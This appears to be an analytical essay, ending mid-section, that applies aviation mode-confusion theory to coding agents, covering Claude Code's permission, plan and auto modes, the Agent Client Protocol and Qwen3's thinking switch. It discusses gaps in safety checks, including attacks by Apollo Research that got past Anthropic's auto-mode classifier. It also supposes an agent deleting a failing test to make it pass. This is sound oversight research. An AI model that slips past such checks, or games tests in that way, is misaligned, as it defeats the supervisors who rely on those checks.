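# Do language-model agents have operating modes?

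## What a mode is and how people lose track of one

A mode is one of a small set of mutually exclusive ways in which a system can behave. The system stays in a mode until a transition, which consists of a change to another mode and the event that causes it. A keyboard with caps lock on is in a mode, and so is a car in reverse gear. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "mode confusion" when a system's behavior does not match the mode a person believes it is in and the mismatch is relevant to safety. They developed the idea largely through research on airliner cockpits. It may also apply to agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools that let them act, because people supervise agents somewhat as pilots supervise an autopilot. Whether it does depends on whether agents have modes.

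### A cruise control that came back on

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a mode error that Degani made in his own car. In slow highway traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to about 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal to override the system and go 60. After about ten miles he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and nothing in the car indicated that it was. His exit ramp sloped down, then up, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the pedal to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control kicked in. The jolt made him lose control of the car, which sped into the intersection. It was late at night, and no other cars were there.

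Nothing in the cruise control had broken. To find the fault, Andre and Degani divide control of the car's speed into five levels, each combining a state of the machine with a state of the driver.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls the speed |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides with the gas pedal |
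| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle |

Pressing the set-speed button at level two takes the car to level five, where the machine holds the speed. Pressing the gas pedal then moves it to level four. The driver controls the speed there, but the machine stays engaged and keeps the car from dropping below 40. Touching the brake moves the car to level three, where the 40 stays in memory but has no effect until the driver presses "resume". Switching the system off returns the car to level one from any level. Each of these changes requires the driver to move a hand or foot. Only the change from level four to level five is automatic, and it happens when the car slows to the stored speed.

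Suppose the driver lifts his foot at 60. At level two the car will keep slowing down, but at level four it will slow to 40 and hold that speed. The switches sit in the same position in both cases, so the outcome can't be predicted from the display and the event alone. Andre and Degani point out that this is true even for a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system, who would know both possible outcomes but not which one to expect.

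The analysis depends on the strict assumption that the driver has no memory. A driver who remembered pressing the button would have been fine. Andre and Degani chose this assumption deliberately, because they think a person should be able to keep track of a machine from its display alone. Ten miles of uneventful driving is a decent argument for that, but it is a single anecdote, told by the man who made the mistake.

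Professionals make this kind of mistake too. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. The second figure covers more than mode mistakes. An automation surprise is any behaviour of an automated system that contradicts its user's expectation, and it can come from a bug or a badly written manual, with no mode involved.

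### Three definitions of a mode

Nancy Leveson, an MIT software safety specialist, defined modes solely in terms of the system, as mutually exclusive sets of its behaviours. Only one set can apply at a time. Rodriguez (2000), in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a thesis Leveson supervised, adds that modes are abstractions on states, a logical way for users to organise the many behaviours of a complex system. One mode can therefore cover a huge number of states. A driver needs one word for a car holding 40 on the flat and a car holding 40 up a hill, though the two differ in throttle, fuel flow and engine temperature.

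Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, defined a mode more narrowly, as a state of the user interface that lasts for a time, belongs to no particular object, and does nothing except determine how the machine interprets the user's input. Andre and Degani's example of a universal remote control fits this definition well. A viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses mute and nothing happens, because in VCR mode the remote does not respond to television commands. The cruise control fits less well, because it also works the throttle when engaged.

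In *The Humane Interface*, the interface designer Jef Raskin defines modes partly by the user's attention. He calls an interface modal with respect to a given gesture, such as a key press, if the machine can respond to that gesture in several ways depending on its current state and the user is not attending to that state. By this test, Degani's cruise control was not modal just after he pressed the button, but became modal at some point in the next ten miles because he stopped attending to its state, even though the machinery had not changed.

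These differences matter for agents. Under Leveson's definition, whether a system has modes depends only on the system, so an engineer could determine it without a user present. Under Raskin's, it also depends on the user, and a machine can gain or lose a mode as the user's attention shifts. Tesler's definition covers only what happens to the user's commands, so it leaves out most of what an automated system does between them. Leveson's is the best starting point for a question about agents, because it allows for behaviour that no user asked for and because a given system can fail to meet it. Raskin's point about attention is still relevant whenever somebody proposes an on-screen indicator as the solution. In text-editing experiments that Buxton reported, a visual indicator reduced mode errors, but a foot pedal for changing mode reduced them more and took less mental effort.

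### Automation that changes mode by itself

A text editor changes mode when somebody presses a key, but an autopilot can change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) drew on their studies of pilots in cockpits with computer displays to argue that more capable and autonomous machines had created new kinds of mode problem. The person in charge has to know more to choose among many modes, and has to keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing to the underlying process. Sarter and Woods expect new forms of error when designers add modes without helping people with this extra work. The older kind of mode error is a wrong action, such as typing a command into the middle of a document. When automation changes modes by itself, a person can also err by doing nothing, because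 nothing signals when to intervene.

*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a conference paper by Rodriguez, Zimmerman, Leveson and colleagues, has the same title as the thesis and gives a worked example. The researchers modelled a flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its planned route. Their system resembles that of the MD-11 airliner, though they made up much of the detail. During a descent, if the aircraft is over the speed limit when it comes within 750 feet of the altitude where that limit begins, the system levels the aircraft off. Once the speed falls to three knots below the limit, the descent starts again. A message about the speed limit appears on one display and later disappears. The display that announces the current mode does not change, so the pilot has no way to know that the system has changed mode.

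Such a change, made without an explicit command from the operator, is an indirect mode transition, one of six design features that Leveson and her co-workers had identified as inviting mode confusion. Another is inconsistent behaviour, where similar situations call for different actions. In the modelled system, an aircraft flying five knots too fast triggers the message "ADD DRAG", and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. At five knots too slow, the message is "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot need do nothing because the system will add thrust by itself if the speed keeps falling. A third feature is unintended side effects, where an action meant to do one thing also does another, as when entering a new target value also changes the mode. The remaining three are ambiguous interfaces (Degani's switches, which looked the same at levels two and four), lack of appropriate feedback, and limits on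 the operator's authority, where the software restricts what the operator can make the machine do.

Even people who know a system well can miss some of its mode transitions. Joshi and colleagues checked the specification of a flight guidance system, the part of an autopilot that computes pitch and roll commands, to find every way it could enter a mode called Roll. Pilots never select Roll directly; it becomes active by default when another mode deactivates. The team started with nineteen known ways to enter Roll and found two more using software that proves properties of a specification. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but nobody familiar with the specification had listed all twenty-one by hand.

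### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) places the wreck about 800 metres up the mountain, 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway.

The autopilot gave the crew two ways to command a descent. In flight path angle mode they entered an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and one button switched between them. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the American aviation regulator, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees,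 or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300. Thirty seconds into the descent the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, and about fifteen seconds later they hit the ground.

The investigators never proved that the crew had the wrong mode. They thought a misunderstanding about the vertical mode or a mistake in setting the number was quite probable, and a fault in the control unit very improbable. The Aviation Safety Network reproduces their finding that the design of the controls could also have contributed. A month after the crash, the investigators approved the French authority's first steps to warn airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022). The display later gained two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300".

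Unlike Degani's car, the A320 did show its mode, both on a label near the number and on the pilots' main flight display. European certification rules required an indication of the active mode and specifically did not accept the position of the selector button as one. A display that distinguishes the modes is therefore necessary for keeping track of them, but it is not enough. Pilots are supposed to back it up by calling out each mode change to one another, which is a way of keeping a log. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism noted that this crew had made no such calls. It also observed that accidents on this generation of aircraft seemed to come more from misuse of systems that were working normally than from serious technical failure.

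### Five properties the theory relies on

In their definitions and cases, these writers make five assumptions about what a machine must be like for the theory to apply to it, though none of them sets these out as a list.

1. The set of modes is small. The cruise control has five levels. The flight guidance system that Joshi and colleagues examined has five lateral and six vertical modes, plus some auxiliary ones, and Rodriguez speaks of dozens in modern avionics. Dozens is already a lot for a pilot, but a manual can list them.

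2. The modes exclude one another. This holds along each dimension of control separately: an aircraft always has a lateral and a vertical mode together, but it cannot follow a vertical speed and a flight path angle at once.

3. A mode persists. It stays in force after the event that started it is over, and so a person can forget it. If the cruise control had needed a thumb on the button the whole time, Degani would have had nothing to forget.

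4. Transitions have definitions. For every mode there is a finite list of events that lead into it and out of it, even if, as with Roll, finding the complete list takes a computer.

5. The machine holds its current mode in a form that a designer can display. The car had no cruise-control lamp, but an engineer could have added one, because somewhere in the system a switch or a memory cell distinguished "engaged" from "not engaged".

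The remedies depend on these properties too. Training requires a list of modes short enough to learn. Some airlines dealt with the A320's flight path angle function by forbidding its use, which makes sense only if a mode can be removed without changing the others. An indicator lamp needs something in the machine to connect to. The approach is still in use. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), again co-authored by Leveson, adapted a general method of hazard analysis to look for mode confusion between human and automated controllers.

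### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical parameters its developer sets by training it on text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

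The temperature $T$ controls how spread out the probabilities are. At a low temperature the top-scoring token has nearly all the probability, and raising the temperature shifts some of it to less likely tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same starting text can lead to different continuations. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw early on can change all the text that follows.

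A model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers add a harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and applies permissions. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the programmer's request, and passes them to the model. The model's output includes a request, in a fixed format, to run the test. If its settings allow that, the harness runs the test, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. The next output might be a request to open a file, and the one after that a request to edit it. The loop continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps, until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it.

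A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step, including instructions, conversation, tool results, and its own earlier output. In the standard arrangement, the context is also all that the model carries from one step to the next, because its parameters stay fixed during the task. Systems store intermediate calculations to save time, but they could recompute these from the same text. When the context grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a shorter summary, a step developers call compaction. The model then has no access to whatever the summary leaves out unless a tool fetches it again.

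So an agent has a past, but that past is stored differently from a cruise control's. In the car, a memory cell held the number 40 and a flag recorded that the system was engaged. A harness has similar flags, which a programmer can look up. But no designer set aside a memory cell for how carefully the model works. Whether it checks its edits or rushes them, and whether it keeps to the request or goes beyond it, depends on the parameters, the whole context and random sampling.

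### The question, and four answers to it

Do agents built on language models have modes in the sense that the theory of mode confusion requires? The sources behind the theory deal with aircraft, cars, text editors and remote controls, so applying it to agents requires inference at every step. If agents have modes, their designers can borrow remedies that aviation has already tried. If they don't, an indicator lamp marked "careful" could be worse than no lamp, because a supervisor would relax, trusting that the agent was in a state it was never in.

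One answer is that an agent's modes are settings that designers build into its harness. A permission mode, for example, governs which actions the agent may take and which need approval. Such settings can have all five properties, but this answer leaves out whatever the model does within them.

A much broader answer counts every distinguishable behaviour as a mode. One could support this with *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, where Bredereke formally defines a mode as a "potential future behaviour". Agents then certainly have modes, but the set is no longer small.

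Others would say that an agent's behaviour varies by degree. An agent can be somewhat more cautious than it was an hour ago, or slightly further from its usual manner, without crossing any boundary. If that is right, the agent's states are not mutually exclusive, and the word "mode" suggests boundaries that do not exist.

The last answer is that agents fall into regimes, which are recognisable patterns of behaviour that nobody need have designed. An agent might start to cut corners, for example, and go on cutting them. Nobody would have specified a regime's transitions. Whether it could still count as a mode depends on whether the pattern persists by itself or the model rebuilds it from the text at every step, and on whether anything in the system would let a supervisor see it. These two properties are the hardest to settle from the outside.

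## The view that designers give agents their modes

The simplest reason to think that agents have modes is that the companies selling them list the modes in their documentation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, each of which sets what the agent can do without first asking the user. In September 2026, the documentation page *Choose a permission mode* listed them as follows.

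| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files, and common file commands such as copying and moving |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automatic check approves, where that check is available |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything |

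A session is in one of these modes at a time. In a terminal, the user switches modes by pressing Shift+Tab, and the status bar shows which one is active. Asking the agent in chat to change the mode doesn't work. These look like ordinary modes under Leveson's definition, which requires mutually exclusive sets of behaviours, because a file edit in a given session either waits for the user's approval or doesn't.

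The model can edit files and run commands only through the harness, the software around it. A supervisor who knows the harness's setting therefore knows a good deal about what the agent can do, however much the model's output varies. This is a reason to count the harness's modes as the agent's, though one could object that they are modes of the software and not of the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a car's cruise control has modes even though the engine's output varies continuously.

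This argument works only if the settings are few enough to keep track of and the agent's behaviour actually follows them. Neither is certain.

### From one list of modes to several lists of options

The Agent Client Protocol sets shared rules for how coding agents communicate with the programs people run them from, such as code editors. Its session modes are very close to the textbook idea. When a session starts, the agent can send the editor a list of modes and the identifier of the active one. Agent Client Protocol's *Interface SetSessionModeRequest*, a reference page for programmers, gives "ask", "architect" and "code" as examples. A mode often changes the model's standing instructions, the tools it can call, and whether the agent asks for permission before running them.

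The user can pick another mode from the list at any time, even while the agent is generating a response. The agent can also change its own mode and notify the editor, commonly at the end of planning. The model calls a special tool to leave the planning mode, and the tool usually asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, the tool sets the new mode.

In the flight management system that Rodriguez and colleagues modelled, the display of the current mode did not change when the system levelled the aircraft off by itself. The protocol has a message for this kind of change, but it doesn't limit the reasons an agent may change its mode. The user can find out that a transition took place, but can't get a list of the events that might cause one from the protocol.

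The protocol's maintainers are now retiring these methods. In October 2025, *Session Config Options*, by Ben Brandt, a lead maintainer, proposed replacing them with a general mechanism that lets an agent offer any list of settings. Brandt explained that a model selector was the obvious next addition after the mode selector. When the developers tried to build one, they found that users also needed to choose how much a given model should think, which seemed to call for another selector. If the protocol hard-coded a place for each selector, it would fill up with optional parts, or programmers would have to force new settings into places that didn't fit. If agents stopped offering modes a few months later, the protocol would still contain methods that nobody used.

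The new options became a stable part of the protocol on 4 February 2026, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Session Config Options stabilized* (2026). Brandt's plan for version 2 records a decision on 28 May to remove the session modes. The Agent Client Protocol team published a first draft of version 2 on 20 July, and version 2 is still a draft.

None of these reasons is that agents lack modes. Brandt was concerned that fixed selectors were too rigid for products that kept changing. Agent Client Protocol's *Session Config Options* keeps modes as one category of option, alongside models and thinking levels. But the category is only meant to help editors with things like icons and keyboard shortcuts, and correct operation must not depend on it.

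The number of possible settings grows quickly under this arrangement. Suppose an agent lets the user turn planning on or off, choose among three permission levels and three effort levels, and pick one of two models. If the choices are independent, the number of configurations is

$$2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36.$$

A switch for faster responses would double that to 72. Agent Client Protocol's *Model config category* notes that some agents already offer speed tiers and a choice of context size. Dependencies between options reduce the number. If one of the two models has no effort setting, the original 36 becomes $2 \times 3 \times (3 + 1) = 24$.

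A person can learn the agent's 36 modes the way a pilot learns a similar number on an aircraft. The flight guidance system that Joshi and colleagues examined has five lateral and six vertical modes, which makes 30 pairs before counting the auxiliary ones. A pilot only has to learn eleven names in two short lists. The agent's 36 configurations likewise reduce to ten labels in four lists.

That works only if each label means the same thing whatever the other settings are. In the protocol, changing one option can change what the others offer, so the agent must send the editor the complete set of options and current values after every change. It also does this when it switches models by itself, for example after hitting a rate limit, so the editor can show the current settings even when nobody asked for the change. But a user who reads "planning: on" in an accurate list of settings still may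 not know what planning permits.

### Three ways to implement a setting

A designer who wants an agent not to edit files while it plans can set this up in three ways. They differ in what happens if the model requests an edit anyway.

The simplest way to give an agent a mode is to put an instruction in its context. For example, the harness can add an instruction not to make edits but leave the editing tool working. The model may still request an edit, depending on its training, the rest of the context, and chance. If it does, the edit goes through.

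A designer can also put a check in the harness, which examines each request before running it and refuses edits. The model can still request edits, but the refused requests don't change any files. However, the check blocks only the edits it recognises. An agent that can't use the editing tool may still be able to change a file by running a shell command, so the harness has to examine shell commands too. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's check for dangerous deletions can miss some commands and is no substitute for a control in the operating system.

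The remaining option is for the designer to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the operating system blocks writes to certain places. It blocks them however the model words the command and whether or not the harness recognises it. In Anthropic's account, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox and other forms of isolation limit what the action can reach once it runs.

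Real products mix the three. Unless someone has turned on a stricter setting, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode that retry needs no approval. The permission mode is only one step in the sequence of checks Anthropic describes for each tool call.

In all of these cases, the harness can store a flag for planning, and the screen can display it. The user can infer from the flag what the agent is able to do if a check or a sandbox enforces it, but learns only what text the model received if there is just an instruction.

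### What plan mode enforces

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is supposed to read the code and propose changes without making any. Published accounts differ on whether an instruction or a check keeps it from editing the code.

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) examines how the feature worked in December 2025. Ronacher found that the harness inserted a fairly short prompt telling the model not to make edits, and added reminders as the session went on. The tools for writing files were still there, although he had assumed that the agent's tools became read-only, and the agent seemed to use one of them to edit its own plan. As far as he could tell, nothing else enforced the restriction. The model could also enter plan mode by calling a tool, which had the same effect as the user pressing the key.

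Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training course lesson, gives the opposite account, in which plan mode itself enforces the restriction and the agent can't edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. The lesson is undated, but its sample plan refers to a document from June 2026.

Anthropic's documentation is more specific than either. In September 2026 it stated that edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where bypass permissions are available. By November, Anthropic had narrowed the exception to interactive sessions in a terminal. In those sessions, the harness instructs the model to plan without editing, but any edit or shell command the model attempts runs without the user's approval. A few actions still need approval, such as a command that the harness recognises as deleting the user's home directory. In the VS Code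 extension's chat panel and in non-interactive runs, the blocks remain even if bypass permissions are available.

So plan mode is currently a check in most sessions and an instruction in some. This may explain Ronacher's finding, because he wrote that he had used Claude Code with all permissions granted from the beginning. If he looked at plan mode in such a session, he saw the case that Anthropic now documents as an exception. This is a guess, because the documentation describes the software of autumn 2026, and plan mode could have worked differently in December 2025. The training lesson doesn't mention the exception.

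The exception applies when bypass permissions are available, even if they aren't on. A user can start a terminal session with an option that adds bypass mode to the list without selecting it. If the user then switches to plan mode, the blocks don't apply, though the session has never been in bypass mode. Anthropic documents only one status-bar label for plan mode in the terminal, "plan mode on". As with Degani's cruise control, two states with different consequences look the same. The label's meaning also depends on another setting, so the user can't learn the lists separately.

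Shell commands add to the problem because one named mode has three sets of rules for them, so strictly speaking it is three modes. In an interactive terminal session with bypass permissions available, the commands run. In other sessions, a second model reviews most of them if auto mode is available and the relevant setting is on, which is the default. Otherwise, commands outside a built-in read-only set wait for the user.

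That is a flaw in the labelling, so plan mode can still be a mode. The designers wrote the code that selects which set of rules applies, so they know which one is in use and could give each set its own label. Plan mode also creates a mode in Tesler's narrow sense, where the state of the interface determines what a key does. Pressing Shift+Tab leaves plan mode if no approval prompt is open. If the prompt is open, the same key approves the plan, and the agent starts editing.

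### A fixed label for a boundary that moves

Auto mode is a harder case. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and it became generally available in July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. By November, it was the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan in recent versions, though an organisation can turn it off.

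In auto mode, the harness first applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid actions. Reading files and editing them in the working directory then mostly go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way.

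The classifier's decision depends on context as well as the command itself. Anthropic gives the example of pushing code to a repository, which can be routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. The classifier's input therefore includes the code's destination. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the input also includes whether any such work exists.

The user's messages also affect which actions the classifier blocks. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow until the user lifts the restriction. Anthropic explains that the harness doesn't store this restriction as a rule; the classifier reads it in the transcript each time, so compaction can remove it. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block on force-pushing, but naming the branch as well can, usually for one action. The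 set of allowed actions can therefore change several times in a session while the status bar continues to show "auto mode on".

This alone doesn't disqualify auto mode, since one mode can cover many states. But auto mode fails the test that Andre and Degani applied to the cruise control, because a user can't predict the outcome from the display and the event together. A driver who knows that the car is holding a speed of 40 can predict what it will do on an unfamiliar hill, while a user who knows that auto mode is on and sees the agent about to run an unfamiliar command has to guess what another model will decide.

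Anthropic's tests give some idea of how blurred the boundary is. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote attacks intended to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These are a company's figures for its own product, and the attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither test gives the rate of misses in everyday use. But in both tests, the classifier let through some actions of the kind auto mode is meant to stop.

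A defender of the designers' view can reasonably reply that Manual mode doesn't have a sharp boundary either, because it depends on the judgement of the person answering the prompts. In the same study, the testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they did worse as sessions went on. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so auto mode was more stable in that respect. Manual is still a mode even when people approve actions carelessly. The two modes differ in who reviews the actions, and the harness determines that unambiguously.

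The reply succeeds, but it reduces what a supervisor can learn from the label. Even who reviews actions can change, because auto mode can suspend itself. In an interactive session, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Anthropic documents this transition, so users can know that it exists, but they can't predict when it will happen because they can't foresee the classifier's decisions.

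### Switches trained into the model

The settings described so far do not change the model itself, but some developers train a model to behave in two distinct ways and switch between them on command. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a family of models that can either write out their reasoning before answering, which developers call thinking, or answer directly, which they call non-thinking. Combining the two in one model saved the cost and complexity of running separate models.

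The Qwen team started with a model that could already think before answering and trained it further on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers. Answers to requests containing the command "/think" began with a marked block of reasoning, while answers to requests containing "/no_think" began with an empty block. The team also included requests with no command and a thinking answer, so that thinking would be the default.

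A program can also set the switch without relying on the command. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software that formats the conversation can insert an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's answer. The model then continues from text in which the thinking appears to be over. The setting is available in the software that applied it, so an indicator lamp could display it.

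The switch has a large effect. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested a mid-sized Qwen3 model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With thinking on, the model got 63% right and its answers averaged 11,394 tokens. With thinking off, it got 24% right and its answers averaged 4,062 tokens.

But turning thinking off did not stop the model from reasoning. In one answer, the reasoning block was empty, but the model wrote phrases such as "wait" in the part meant for the user. Across three sizes of model and three sets of problems, the study's judge classed 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers as containing implicit reasoning. Those percentages depend on what counts as reasoning, since it is hard to solve a competition problem without any. Still, an average of 4,062 tokens is much longer than a direct answer would be.

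Researchers call this leakage. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the non-thinking setting as an "unstable halfway mode" between answering directly and reasoning explicitly. It argues that this happens because both behaviours use the same parameters, so training one interferes with the other. The researchers built a model with an architecture that separates the two, and its non-thinking answers were shorter, with far less leakage. They don't claim to have solved the problem in general. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that more training data also made non-thinking answers much shorter, so architecture may not be the whole explanation.

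Later training can unintentionally move the boundary between modes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined models trained further by trial and error with thinking switched off. They became more accurate in that setting, but much of the improvement came from behaviour that had previously belonged to the thinking setting. The opposite happened in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), where researchers trained Qwen3 models to assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Afterwards, the models no longer used the thinking process to answer these coding questions, even with thinking mode on.

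A software update can also change a cruise control, but its engineers specify what "engaged" will mean in the new version. Here the meaning changed as a side effect of training for something else. The model's parameters stay fixed within a session, so this is a problem for people who move between versions. Developers still use the design. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested thinking and non-thinking settings in Qwen models up to Qwen3.7-Max.

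### How the settings score on the five properties

None of these sources applies the theory of mode confusion, so the scores below are inferences from how the settings work. The scores are for the behaviour that each label leads a user to expect. The stored settings would score higher, because each has a definite value that software can display.

| Setting | Small set | Exclusive | Persists | Defined transitions | Displayable |
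|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode as an instruction | Yes | No | Not guaranteed | No | Only the setting |
| Plan mode as a check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if retries outside it are off | Yes |
| Auto mode | Yes | Partly | Yes, apart from the fallback | Partly | Only who reviews |
| Trained thinking switch | Yes | Partly | Yes, within one model version | Partly | Only the setting |
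| All options together | Only if they don't interact | Yes, within each option | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Plan mode scores so differently in its two forms because an agent can still do what an instruction forbids. If an agent edits a file after being told to plan, it has moved from one set of behaviours to the other without a transition in the harness. The reminders that Ronacher found make this less likely, but they can't rule it out. With a check, the harness blocks any edit it recognises until the user allows the transition by approving the plan.

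The thinking switch gets "partly" for exclusivity because of leakage, and also because there is a behaviour between the two trained ones. The Qwen3 Technical Report notes that the models could answer from unfinished reasoning, though nobody had trained them to. That ability is useful for limiting computation, but it also means that a designer who sets out to create two modes can end up with a range.

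This view is therefore right about settings that the harness or the operating system enforces. These are modes in the full sense, and the remedies from aviation should apply to them. But they leave much of the agent's behavior undetermined. In accept-edits mode, an agent with a failing test can repair the code or delete the test. Claude Code permits both without asking, and the status bar looks the same either way.

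## The view that every distinguishable behaviour is a mode

In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) count two situations as different modes if the machine might later behave differently in a way that matters for safety, regardless of what the designers had in mind. By this test, an agent that will repair the code is in a different mode from one that will delete the failing test, even if the status bar looks the same.

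The two computer scientists at the University of Bremen wrote the definition for machines that share control with a person. They tried it on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair whose user steers with a joystick while software brakes for obstacles or steers around them. They did not have language models in mind, so the steps below from the wheelchair to agents are inferences.

### From states to modes

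The definition starts with the machine as its user sees it. The user can't see flags or memory cells, only events, such as the joystick moving forward or the wheelchair starting to roll. The events so far determine which futures are possible. If two histories of events leave exactly the same futures open, the user can't ever tell them apart by what happens next, so they leave the machine in the same state, and a state is therefore a potential future behaviour.

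This produces a great many states. In Bredereke's example, a wheelchair whose wheels are about to turn to 30 degrees is in a different state from one whose wheels are about to turn to 35, but the difference doesn't affect whether the wheelchair avoids an obstacle. The next step is to reduce the description to what matters for safety, and a mode is a state of this reduced description. Rolland's speed command could take 127 values, the whole numbers from −42 to 84 centimetres per second. The reduced description has three: standing still, slow and fast.

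By this definition, Degani's cruise control was in different modes at levels two and four, even though the switches looked the same.

### Refinement

A machine can surprise its user by doing something the user had ruled out, or by failing to do something the user was counting on. If it can do neither, it "refines" the user's mental model, just as a finished building can satisfy a plan that left the colour of the doors open.

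Bredereke and Lankenau give the example of a telephone. After dialling, the user expects either an alert tone or a busy tone, without knowing which. Either is fine, but the phone must not start ringing by itself or stay silent.

To write this down, they use a formal language in which a trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a pair $(s, X)$. It means that after the trace $s$, the machine may refuse every event in the set $X$. A machine $P$ refines a mental model $S$ if

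$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(S) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(S).$$

The first condition rules out unexpected events, and the other rules out unexpected refusals. Three possible phones show what each condition does.

| Phone's behaviour after dialling | Traces within the model? | Failures within the model? | User surprised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the busy tone | Yes | Yes | No |
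| Rings by itself | No | No | Yes |
| Stays silent | Yes | No | Yes |

The silent phone passes the first condition because it never does anything wrong. It fails the second because it refuses both tones at once, and the user's model allows it to refuse only one.

The phone that always gives the busy tone is not equivalent to the user's model, which also allows for an alert tone. Several researchers, including Leveson, would require the two to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau think this requirement is too strict, because a user who knows that either tone may come will not be surprised by one of them. They call any breakdown of refinement an automation surprise, and they call it a mode confusion only if it still occurs after both the machine and the mental model have been reduced to what matters for safety.

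### A surprise that arrives two inputs late

An example from the same paper shows how a user can be wrong for some time without noticing. The machine has four modes and two inputs, a and b. The user's mental model has only three modes, and in it both inputs lead from the second mode to the third. In the machine, input a does lead to the third mode, but input b leads to a fourth mode that the user doesn't know about.

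| Step | Input | Machine's output | Output the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | x | x |
| 2 | b | y | y |
| 3 | a | z | z |
| 4 | a | z | x |

The machine's mode first differs from the one the user expects at the second input, when the machine enters the fourth mode. The user can't see this yet, because the outputs at the second and third inputs are the expected ones. The first unexpected output comes at the fourth input. A user who happened to press *a* four times would get *x*, *y*, *z*, *x*, as expected, and would have no reason to doubt the model.

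If agents behave like this machine, things may go wrong well before the step that surprises a supervisor. An agent that deletes a folder at step 40 may have misread an instruction at step 12 and taken 27 unremarkable steps in between. A long run without surprises is also weak evidence that the supervisor understands the agent, unless the run included inputs that would have shown a difference.

### Almost every context is its own state

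For an agent, the history is the context, together with anything the agent has changed outside it, such as files. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can follow any context, however unlikely. Every context therefore leaves the same futures open, except for those that the harness or the environment makes impossible. Under a literal reading of the definition, the only modes are then those that the harness enforces, which is the designers' view again. Software often discards very unlikely tokens before one is chosen, but then the modes depend on where somebody set the cut-off.

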